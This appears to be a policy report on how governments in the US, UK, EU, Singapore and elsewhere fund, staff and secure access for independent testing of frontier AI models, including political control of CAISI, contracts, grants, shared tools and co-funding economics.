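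Public inspectors in other industries rarely work on these terms. Stein and colleagues studied inspection regimes and recorded when each public body could obtain information. Bodies overseeing nuclear cybersecurity, medical devices and aviation, where officials are most involved, could obtain it on demand, while those overseeing power grids and company accounts could do so only if they suspected a problem. CAISI and UK AISI therefore do work similar to that of aviation inspectors but lack their right to see the product.

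Compulsion also has limits. A law that requires a developer to open an interface to its model can't easily make the developer's best engineer help testers bring out the model's full capabilities. A company could therefore comply with a request and still leave the Commission with a weak test. Compulsory access is most useful as a backstop that gives companies a reason to cooperate before anyone invokes it.

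New York State has chosen a third arrangement, in which a public centre tests models without special access and can study only what companies disclose publicly. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. From January 2027, a state law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, which will give the scientists more to read but no access to unreleased models.

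### How the White House tightened control

The American centre lost much of its independence during 2026, as the administration became more worried about models that can carry out cyberattacks.

In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, and had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later.

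In May, the announcement of the three new agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said White House officials had ordered its removal.

In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies a leading role in testing. The order, as published in the Federal Register, calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then submit these models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call's *Executive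 order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order has NIST help design the process, but some officials complained that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

The same month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order, the Hindustan Times reported. CAISI kept testing models internally. The White House announced on August 3 that the testing framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

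There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Test questions lose their value if developers can train on them, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could guide an attacker. However, the Cato Institute (2026) objects that the secrecy also covers the criteria, the companies taking part and the identity of the trusted partners. The government could publish each model's name, test date and broad verdict without revealing any test questions. Without at least that information, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are demanding.

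In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its leaders answer to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. By then CAISI had taken its present name, CAISSI. A week later, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross, who had helped to stop the centre's publications, and to science adviser Michael Kratsios.

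According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI had no permanent director as of November 8, and the head of NIST was filling in. Officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. The centre was still not publishing three months after the White House had declared the framework final, and Congress had begun asking why in August.

### Why a public tester may not stay independent

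A politically controlled tester could soften a finding to protect a favoured company or exaggerate one to punish a company that has fallen out with the government. Politicians could also influence it less visibly by changing what it tests. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An institute could test honestly for cyberattacks and never look at these other harms.

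American lawmakers have traditionally protected regulators by giving them commissioners whom the president can't dismiss at will. The Supreme Court largely ruled this out in June 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission to advance his policies, despite a law limiting such removals. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) concludes that an AI regulator with this kind of independence is no longer possible.

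Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh reach a similar conclusion in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They expect the ruling to significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. They also cite *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision that ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They propose that private auditors do the testing, under a federal body that accredits the auditors and assigns their work.

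The ruling changed less for CAISSI than this argument may suggest, because CAISSI was never an independent commission and the White House removed Burns two months before the court ruled. *Slaughter* did take away one remedy, since Congress can no longer expect to protect a new testing agency by limiting the president's power to fire its leaders. The federation's own proposal has the weakness of any licensing scheme, because the president could pressure the officials who accredit the private auditors.

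Wilf-Townsend thinks adding private auditors would still help. A politician can direct an agency's staff every day, but can influence a private auditor only occasionally, through a grant or a licence review. He gives an example from June 2026, when Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models three days after their launch. Anthropic said the order did not explain the security concern in detail. The public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and the company's self-interested denial. An outside evaluator with its own results could have helped people judge. CAISI might have done the same if it had still been allowed to publish.

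Wilf-Townsend accepts that government must keep its own national security reviews, so his argument gives little reason to close CAISSI.

*Slaughter* does not apply in Europe, but European testers are also exposed to political influence. UK AISI is part of a ministry, so its independence depends partly on ministers choosing not to interfere. The Commission both makes policy and enforces the AI Act, so it could have diplomatic or industrial reasons to be lenient with a company.

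### Whether closeness to power helps

Supporters of the new American arrangement argue that working near the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about influence has some force because CAISSI can't stop a release, so a frightening test result achieves little unless it reaches somebody who can act on it. A White House official told The Information, in the report CNA relayed, that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

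The promised money had not appeared in CAISSI's allocation by November, which was still $10 million, although the change was only weeks old and budgets move slowly. Before the move to the White House, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. This support deserves some caution, because the companies had their own reason to prefer a civilian centre they already knew. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that developers might worry about security officials slowing their releases.

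An institute can have both influence and public credibility. Congress could require CAISI to brief the White House immediately and to publish a summary within a fixed time, with narrow exceptions for classified details. *Slaughter* concerns the power to fire officials and doesn't by itself prevent Congress from requiring publication. But in May 2026 CAISI still had no permanent basis in law, and draft bills to provide one had not passed.

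### How many staff a public tester needs

Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI if the risks remained high and a few companies still dominated the market. They counted the relevant staff at existing regulators and scaled each number to an American AI industry worth $25 billion:

staff for AI = regulator's staff × ($25 billion ÷ size of the regulated industry)

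AI revenue has grown several times over since then. The total for 2026 depends on which companies and products count as advanced AI, so the last column below uses a round $150 billion, six times the original figure.

| Regulator's field | Actual staff | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 7,500–12,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 3,600–5,400 |
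| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 600–1,200 |

The answer depends heavily on the industry chosen for comparison. At any level of revenue, the nuclear figure is roughly ten times the medical one. The formula implies that the nuclear estimate is based on a regulated industry of only $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion, so each of its 40 officials adds a lot to the scaled-up figure.

A deeper flaw of scaling by revenue is that, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, an industry's size doesn't necessarily track its need for audits. If a developer doubles its revenue by selling the same model to twice as many customers, the institute still has only one model to test.

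Counting the tests is a better way to estimate how many staff an institute needs. Stein and colleagues assume that one threat may need up to 12 auditors. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 15 major models a year, that each model needs tests for five threats, and that 12 people spend six weeks on each threat. That comes to 5,400 weeks of work a year. If each person works 45 weeks a year, the institute needs 120 testers, plus managers and people to develop new tests.

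Testing for five threats would still require 120 people if the industry's revenue doubled, but adding a sixth threat would raise the number to 144. Better testing methods could require even more people. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way, so testers need to examine every step the agent took. If this doubled the time per test, the original five threats would require 240 people.

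If CAISI employed 120 testers, its $10 million would come to about $83,000 each, which would have to cover salaries, computing power and secure facilities. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* summarises a proposal for a much larger centre that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. UK AISI's annual budget already falls within the range for running costs.

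## Contracts, grants and shared tools

A government that can't hire enough testers can pay outside ones or give them resources they lack. The European Commission buys tests from outside groups, the United Kingdom funds researchers and gives away software, and Singapore matches companies with professional testers. The terms affect how freely outside evaluators can work, because whoever supplies the money, computers or model can usually withdraw them.

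### The Commission buys tests

The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but it also needs people who know how to test one. In 2025 its AI Office, which supervises these models, opened a €9,080,000 tender for technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The EU's Digital Europe Programme is funding the tender, and bids closed on August 25, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

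The Commission split the work into six lots. Five cover one kind of risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets out similar duties for the winners of the five risk lots. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and to set risk thresholds. They then build new tests, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also brief the AI Office regularly on new models and incidents and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies on request.

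FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the three-year CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consulting firm Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical work, in a group that includes the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. That project began in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028, according to the firm's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

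The new tests will be private to the Commission, which keeps developers from training their models on the questions. But it also means that other evaluators can't check or reuse the tests, and that the contractors have less to publish. SecureBio (2026) plans to supply ready-made tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, along with new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also give tests to human experts so that the Commission can compare their scores with a model's. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI. Two governments can save money by using the same supplier, but they may also miss the same risks.

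The budget is small for this much work. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, an online post by a procurement adviser, put the CBRN lot at €1.8 million. Over three years, that comes to €600,000 a year, or €100,000 a year for each of the six organisations if they split it equally. An uplift study with enough participants to give a clear answer could use much of a year's funding. If all six lots last three years, the whole tender costs about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of UK AISI's budget.

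The same adviser complained in *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* that the usual consultancies win EU tenders because they know the paperwork, although most know little about AI. He sells help with bids, so he had a reason to emphasise the problem. Specialists in AI safety and biosecurity won the CBRN lot, which counts against his claim. The sociotechnical result fits it a little better, though Technopolis had helped the AI Office prepare its Code of Practice and brought in technical partners.

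As with Hart's prison contract, the Commission can easily check whether a contractor held the workshops and delivered the template, but not how hard its red-teamers attacked a model. Some contractors may also help the Commission examine developers they work for. Anthropic, for example, lists SecureBio among its outside evaluators.

Governments can also pay for reviews of their own testers. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, paid about £64,000 for a review of UK AISI's risk assessment methods, according to its *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. This is a cheap way to have the institute checked by people outside government, as long as the ministry lets them publish an unfavourable verdict.

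### British grants for research

A contract tells the supplier what to deliver. With a grant, the government names a subject and researchers propose the work.

UK AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported. It awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so it could support 25 to 100 projects. Universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad can apply, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the grant, a condition meant to stop public money from replacing private money.

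An earlier programme instead funded "systemic" safety research, including work on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that use AI. The government announced up to £8.5 million for it at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Computer Weekly reported, and said it might fund the most promising projects again later. UK AISI then chose 20 projects for seed grants of up to £200,000 each, according to its announcement, *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Those grants could total £4 million at most, less than half of the announced sum. Much of the research may never involve testing a frontier model, so the full £8.5 million shouldn't count as spending on evaluation.

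Grants give the government new methods and more people who understand the subject. Academic researchers normally keep control of their work and publish it, so a grant is better than a contract for studying questions whose answers might embarrass the government. But UK AISI can't use a grant to get an answer within a month. A developer may release several models before an academic project finishes.

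Money also doesn't give researchers access to an unreleased model. A university team could spend £200,000 on a test of whether models hide their abilities and still have to run it through the same public interface as any other customer. UK AISI could run the team's test during its own access period, but the institute would decide which version of the model to test, how many times to run the test and which results the team could see.

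### Free software

Evaluators spend much of their time on software that has little to do with the risk they are studying. They have to connect to each company's model, record every answer, restart crashed runs and calculate scores. UK AISI built Inspect to do these jobs and released it in 2024 under an open-source licence, so anyone can use, copy or change it.

A test in Inspect has three main parts:

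- a dataset of questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers
- a "solver", which sets how the model works on each task, from giving a single reply to using tools over many steps
- a "scorer", which marks the result, sometimes with the help of a second AI model

An evaluator can change one part without changing the others. For example, to find out whether a model failed a hacking task because its tools were poor, the evaluator can keep the tasks and the scorer and write a better solver. The evaluator can also run the same test on several companies' models with few changes.

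METR, which had built a similar tool called Vivaria, now advises new projects to use Inspect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run benchmarks with it. Their adoption is good evidence that Inspect saves work, but weaker evidence that tests have become more accurate, because evaluators can run a badly designed test in Inspect as easily as a good one. Widespread use also means that a scoring error in the shared code could affect many evaluators at once, although any of them could find the error because the code is open.

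Free software creates less dependence than anything else a government can supply. UK AISI doesn't choose what Inspect's users test or control what they publish, and if it stopped maintaining the software, others could carry on with the existing code. But evaluators still have to find model access, computing power and staff.

### Singapore matches testers with companies

Singapore's government launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to bring together organisations that use AI and firms that test it. For example, a hospital that uses an AI model to summarise patients' records may want an outside test but not know whom to ask. The pilot could match it with a testing firm that has the skills but needs a real product to practise on.

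The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran the pilot. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and the participants came from Singapore and eight other places, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* counts ten industries and more than 100 participants, and says the findings came out on May 29, less than four months after the launch.

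The exercise had five rules. Each application had to use at least one large language model or a model that handles other media, and it had to be already in use or heading for use. Testing had to cover the technology itself, not just the company's procedures, and the whole application as well as the underlying model. The testers had to work for a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. The AI Verify Foundation wanted the results to inform future standards, and perhaps a system for accrediting testers.

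The pilot found that the risk depends heavily on the setting. An invented fact matters more in a clinic than in a customer service chat. Applications can also fail in ways that a test of the model alone would miss, since companies connect the model to their own databases and older software. According to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, the organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. A government that automates its tests to cut costs should still expect to pay for experts.

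IMDA then drew on the pilot to draft a voluntary "Starter Kit" that companies outside it could also use to test for four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and deliberate attacks. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* also promised to build the pilot's lessons into its open-source testing tools and to continue the matching service, perhaps as an "assurance clinic".

The 17 organisations are a poor guide to how well testing would work elsewhere, because companies that agree to an outside test are probably more confident or more careful than average. The pilot also had no comparison group, so a government can't tell from the case studies how many faults the companies would have found on their own.

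Matching is also easier for applications than for frontier models. A bank can give a tester access to its own chatbot, but not to the internals of a model it rents from another company. Only a few companies could grant that access, and they already know the evaluators. A broker would therefore help more if it could offer developers a safer way to give evaluators access.

### Testing without revealing secrets

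In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for analysing data that its owners don't want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but it can't pay its partner.

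Both sides may have secrets to protect. Suppose government scientists have 200 questions drawn from classified research on pathogens, and a developer refuses to let its model's weights leave its control. Sending the questions to the developer would reveal what the government considers dangerous, while the developer would risk losing its most valuable asset if it sent the weights to the government.

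A secure enclave is protected hardware that can run a test without either side revealing its secret material to the other. Both sides first agree on a program that will run the test. The enclave gives them a signed record of the program it has loaded, which they can check against the one they agreed on. Each side then sends its secret material in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts it internally, runs the questions and releases only the agreed result, such as a total score.

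Staff from OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI had already worked on this approach in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues). OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse information without seeing or copying it (ExecutiveGov, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). OpenMined claims in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the method has worked on a commercial frontier-class model.

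The scientists and the developer still have to agree on which results the scientists can see. If the scientists see only a total score, they can't tell whether the model refused a question or didn't know the answer. Seeing every reply would tell them more, but someone might steal the transcripts and learn from them too. The developer also has to agree to take part. Secure computing removes a good reason for refusing access, so it would help with a company that is really worried about leaks, but not with one that expects a bad result.

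CAISI's agreement also covers more than weapons testing. NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards for measuring AI, including how much AI raises workers' productivity. The announcement set out research plans but reported no results.

### Who controls the test and who controls the infrastructure

An evaluator who depends on someone else's computers or credits might avoid findings that would put that access at risk. Adan and colleagues built a framework for studying this dependence and called it PAAI, after its four parts. "Power" covers who designs the test and who controls the infrastructure. "Access" covers the terms of access and how long they last. "Adequacy" covers whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the AI. "Independence" means that evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone's approval.

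A search for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 began with more than 200 sources, of which 47 were examined closely and 12 met the criteria. Three researchers independently classified every project using public documents, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They counted infrastructure as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controlled it for the funded period and the provider couldn't withdraw it at will. A research grant met this standard, but free cloud credits met it only in part.

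They rated the independence of African participants in eight projects:

| Project | Who designed the test | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test in ten languages | Others | Others | None |
| Kenya's part in the joint test of AI agents | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench | African teams | Others | Partial |
| InkubaLM | African team | Partly the team | Partial |
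| Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti | African teams | African teams | High |

In two of the remaining projects, no African author had a role in design or analysis. The last two reviewed other people's work without running a model.

Uhura depended on a company whose models it tested. African researchers translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI gave them free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its results, but OpenAI could have ended the credits, and the team saw only the models' inputs and outputs. IrokoBench had to combine support from five short-term sources.

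The study's main finding, that control over design alone gave partial independence at most, follows largely from its coding rules. The rules reserved a "high" rating for teams that controlled how the test ran, and rated teams as "partial" if they depended on infrastructure that someone could withdraw. A team without its own infrastructure therefore had almost no way to score "high". Adan and colleagues accept that their definitions build in part of the link between control and independence, but they treat the limit on what design alone can achieve as an additional finding from the cases.

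The two highly independent projects were both cheap. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of processor time from a foundation grant. SAfriSenti's team classified the sentiment of tweets with university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. But neither team needed a frontier developer's permission, because Sunbird tested models it had trained itself and SAfriSenti adapted existing ones. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether more money would make an evaluator of a closed model independent.

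A lack of computing power wasn't always the obstacle, either. Researchers in Barcelona used one ordinary graphics card to test an AI model on ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals supplied the scans but had no documented part in the analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority, which governments can't provide through cloud credits.

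#### Governments that depend on other governments

Adan and colleagues also studied three joint testing exercises by the international network of government AI institutes, to see whether these patterns were limited to poorer countries. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led an exercise on one of Meta's Llama models. In February 2025, the network ran tests in ten languages and on cyberattacks, and in July it tested AI agents. Singapore and the United Kingdom have a recorded role in all three exercises, and the other eight institutes have one in two each. The table groups the institutes by what they did.

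| Part in leading and running the tests | Institutes | Exercises in which they led or designed something new |
|---|---|---|
| Led all or part of every exercise, and ran models each time | Singapore, United Kingdom | All three |
| Led and ran models once | Japan, United States | One each |
| Never led, but ran models twice | Australia | Two |
| Never led, but ran models once | France, South Korea, EU AI Office | France two, South Korea one, EU AI Office none |
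| Never led, with no recorded model runs | Canada, Kenya | Kenya one, Canada none |

Whoever led an exercise also ran the models. In the agent test, Singapore ran Kenya's ten tasks on its own platform, Moonshot, and set the scoring. Kenya has no recorded model runs, but neither does Canada, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Canada may have preferred to work on translation and analysis, and so may Kenya.

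Control over scoring matters because automated scorers make mistakes. In the July exercise they disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and were usually least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the scorers. But a leading role evidently doesn't guarantee a scorer that works in one's own language. Japan jointly led the February exercise, yet the scorer did worst in Japanese, disagreeing with reviewers 18.9% of the time.

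All of this evidence comes from documents, which may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than everyone else's. An institute with no recorded model runs may still have done some. Private contract terms were unavailable. The three coders settled every case by discussion, so there is no statistic for how often they first disagreed. Kenya's work appears both among the African projects and in the joint tests, so the second set of cases doesn't independently confirm the first. The main limitation is that the study classified who controlled each evaluation but did not measure whether dependent evaluators softened their findings.

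#### Better terms for outside evaluators

Adan and colleagues propose terms that would reduce the dependence. Participants in a joint test would receive models and computing power directly, under written access terms lasting several years. Each would lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. Each could also publish separately and keep using the tools it helped to build.

National governments could use similar terms, but they first need to decide whom the evaluator should be independent of. The Commission's contractors have less reason to please developers than an evaluator who relies on a company's goodwill for access, because the Commission can compel it. But they have more reason to please the Commission, which pays them and keeps the tests. This dependence is acceptable when the Commission needs evidence for its own enforcement decision, since it will have to defend that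 decision itself.

For research that might show a government's own tests to be weak, a grant with a firm right to publish works better than a contract, provided the researchers also have access to the models. UK AISI could negotiate two years of access for the teams it funds, on terms that prevent the developer from withdrawing it over an unwelcome result. For a team studying closed models, this would probably help more than doubling the grant.

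## Joint funding and whether public money adds to private money

Governments and companies sometimes pay for the same safety research or testing facility. A ministry that runs such a scheme usually announces the combined sum, so readers may credit the scheme with money that the companies would have spent anyway. Economists say that public money "crowds in" private money when it causes companies to spend more, and "crowds out" private money when it causes them to spend less.

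### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, UK AISI started the Alignment Project to pay outside researchers for work aimed at making AI systems act as people intend. Most of this work isn't evaluation in the narrow sense, but evaluators can use the results.

The project began with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital for start-ups, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's grant at $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added that month.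 The announcements don't break down the rest, so outsiders can't tell how much the British government paid or whether the total includes the AWS credits.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported that more than 800 teams applied, and that the institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. An adviser helped each shortlisted team improve its proposal, and a panel independent of the advisers then scored it. However, each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Funders other than the British government may also set different grant terms, according to the institute's *How to apply*.

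The project therefore works partly as a single fund and partly as a shared pool of applications from which several funders can choose. For example, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supports four projects through Canada's own AI safety programme, giving each $165,000 for a year plus computing and expert help (CIFAR, 2026). OpenAI says that its grant does not influence the selection process and only lets the coalition fund more projects that have already been vetted.

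Most of the research is less than a year old, so the only published outcome so far is a list of grants. One grant supports LawZero, a non-profit developing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily. Another supports Stanford researchers who want to make the results of AI training more predictable.

In February, the UK AI Security Institute expected to open a second funding round that summer. By August, the institute said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. The new company money evidently didn't secure another round on the expected schedule.

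### The National AI Research Resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers computing time, data and access to models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, put NSF's investment at $30 million and industry's donated goods and services at $80 million.

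According to NSF, NVIDIA pledged $30 million in support for the pilot, including $24 million of computing on its cloud platform, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects. Other federal agencies also contributed services, including time on the Department of Energy's Summit supercomputer and advice on testing from NIST.

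NSF leads in allocating these resources, but donors can restrict how their donations are used. Anthropic, for example, offered ten researchers access to its Claude model for work on climate change, which would not have helped someone who wanted to test Claude for dangerous abilities.

By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Many are in other sciences, such as identifying crop pests or planning cancer treatment, but some bear directly on AI safety. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes how researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the computing to study whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. NSF says many teams would have found their work difficult or impossible without NAIRR. This suggests that NAIRR helped researchers, but it doesn't show what the donors would otherwise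 have done with their computers.

NSF is now making the pilot permanent. It awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for coordination, not computers or research, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, and NSF did not require the centre to find matching funds. Researchers will still rely on companies and other public programmes for computing.

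Congress could change both public and private contributions to NAIRR. A House committee proposed $25 million for the NAIRR pilot in fiscal year 2026, though this was not a final budget, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). A separate bill, the CREATE AI Act, would write NAIRR into law and let it accept private donations, according to OpenMined's *Two Years In*. OpenMined is a NAIRR partner, so it has an interest in the programme's growth.

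### Europe's testing facilities

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) let European companies test nearly finished AI products in real-world conditions. A company might test a farm robot in a field before selling it. The four facilities cover farming and food, health, manufacturing, and cities, and have sites in 16 member states.

Each testing and experimentation facility has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and together they have over €220 million, according to the European Commission's *Testing and experimentation facilities*. The Commission announced in *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions* (2023) that it is paying €110 million over five years. Its *Testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs)* explains that the other half can come from national or regional governments, the partners' own resources, or other EU funds. The matching is therefore largely between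 public bodies.

In a newer call, for a facility that would test security-sensitive technology, public money covers all eligible costs, with half from the EU and up to half from member states, according to a summary by Tiko Pro, a funding consultancy. The Commission sets the conditions for such a facility, and the group that wins the call runs it. If a member state had already planned to build the test site, the EU's half might mostly replace national money.

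The Commission's descriptions of the facilities mostly cover budgets and services, so it is hard to judge from them how many products improved because of a test, or how many companies would have paid a private laboratory. The facilities test finished products, so they don't solve the problem of access to unreleased frontier models. They are more useful as an example of how to share the cost of expensive physical sites.

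### What a matching ratio leaves out

A matching ratio compares what each side paid. UIDP's figures for NAIRR give about $2.70 of industry support for each dollar from NSF. In a different project, to build open AI models for science, NSF contributed $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million, which is close to an even match. Neither ratio reveals whether the public money caused any of the private spending. For that, one would have to compare the companies' actual spending with what they would have spent without the government:

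private money drawn in = actual private spending − private spending without the public money

Suppose a government and a group of companies each put £10 million into a testing centre. Without the government, the companies would have spent £6 million on similar tests. The public £10 million therefore led to £4 million of extra private spending, or 40p for each public pound, although the headline ratio is one to one. The table shows the result for other assumptions about what the companies would have spent without the government.

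| Companies would have spent anyway | Private money drawn in | Increase in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10 million | £20 million |
| £6 million | £4 million | £14 million |
| £10 million | £0 | £10 million |
| £13 million | −£3 million | £7 million |

The announcement would be the same in all four cases. Even when the public money attracts no private money, it adds £10 million of testing, which could be worth having. Public money crowds out private money only in the last row, where the companies cut £3 million from their planned spending.

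Donated services make the ratio even harder to interpret. A cloud company may value an hour of donated computing at its list price, though an hour on an otherwise idle machine costs it much less. It may also hope that researchers who learn its platform will later become customers. Some researchers won't use all their credits. The public figure can also be incomplete, since the $30 million for NAIRR excludes contributions from agencies other than NSF.

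OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project could be crowding in. UK AISI had already collected and reviewed hundreds of proposals, so OpenAI could support outside research without building its own selection process. But OpenAI also says it wants to support independent research, and it might otherwise have given the same $7.5 million to another fund. In that case, the grant would not have increased total funding for alignment research.

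### Evidence from other research

Economists have tried for decades to estimate what companies would have spent without public money. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 33 sets of results, 11 of which showed public money replacing private money overall. Nine of the 19 results for individual firms or parts of firms showed this, compared with 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

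This kind of count gives a weak study the same weight as a strong one. David and his co-authors also warned that public and private spending can rise together for some other reason. For example, a scientific breakthrough might attract both governments and companies to a field, and a careless researcher would then attribute the companies' spending to the government's. The same mistake would be easy to make in AI, where private investment has grown very quickly. Public money can also raise researchers' pay, so that companies spend more but get no more research.

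In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tried to isolate the effect of public research funding on private research spending, using data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Governments often fund research in industries that are already promising, so the economists looked at changes in defence research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and politics. The United States, for example, raised military research spending after the attacks of September 2001 for reasons unrelated to how promising its companies' own research was.

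One study estimated that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 4.3%. Employment of researchers also rose, so higher pay didn't explain the whole increase. The effect in pounds depends on how much each side already spends. If the government spends £10 million and companies spend £30 million, an extra £1 million of public money leads companies to spend about £1.3 million more. If companies spend £5 million instead, the same public increase leads them to add only about £215,000.

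In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cutoff. Howell compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, which were probably similar in other ways. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. It also led to more patents and revenue. Second-stage grants of about $1 million did little to attract more venture capital.

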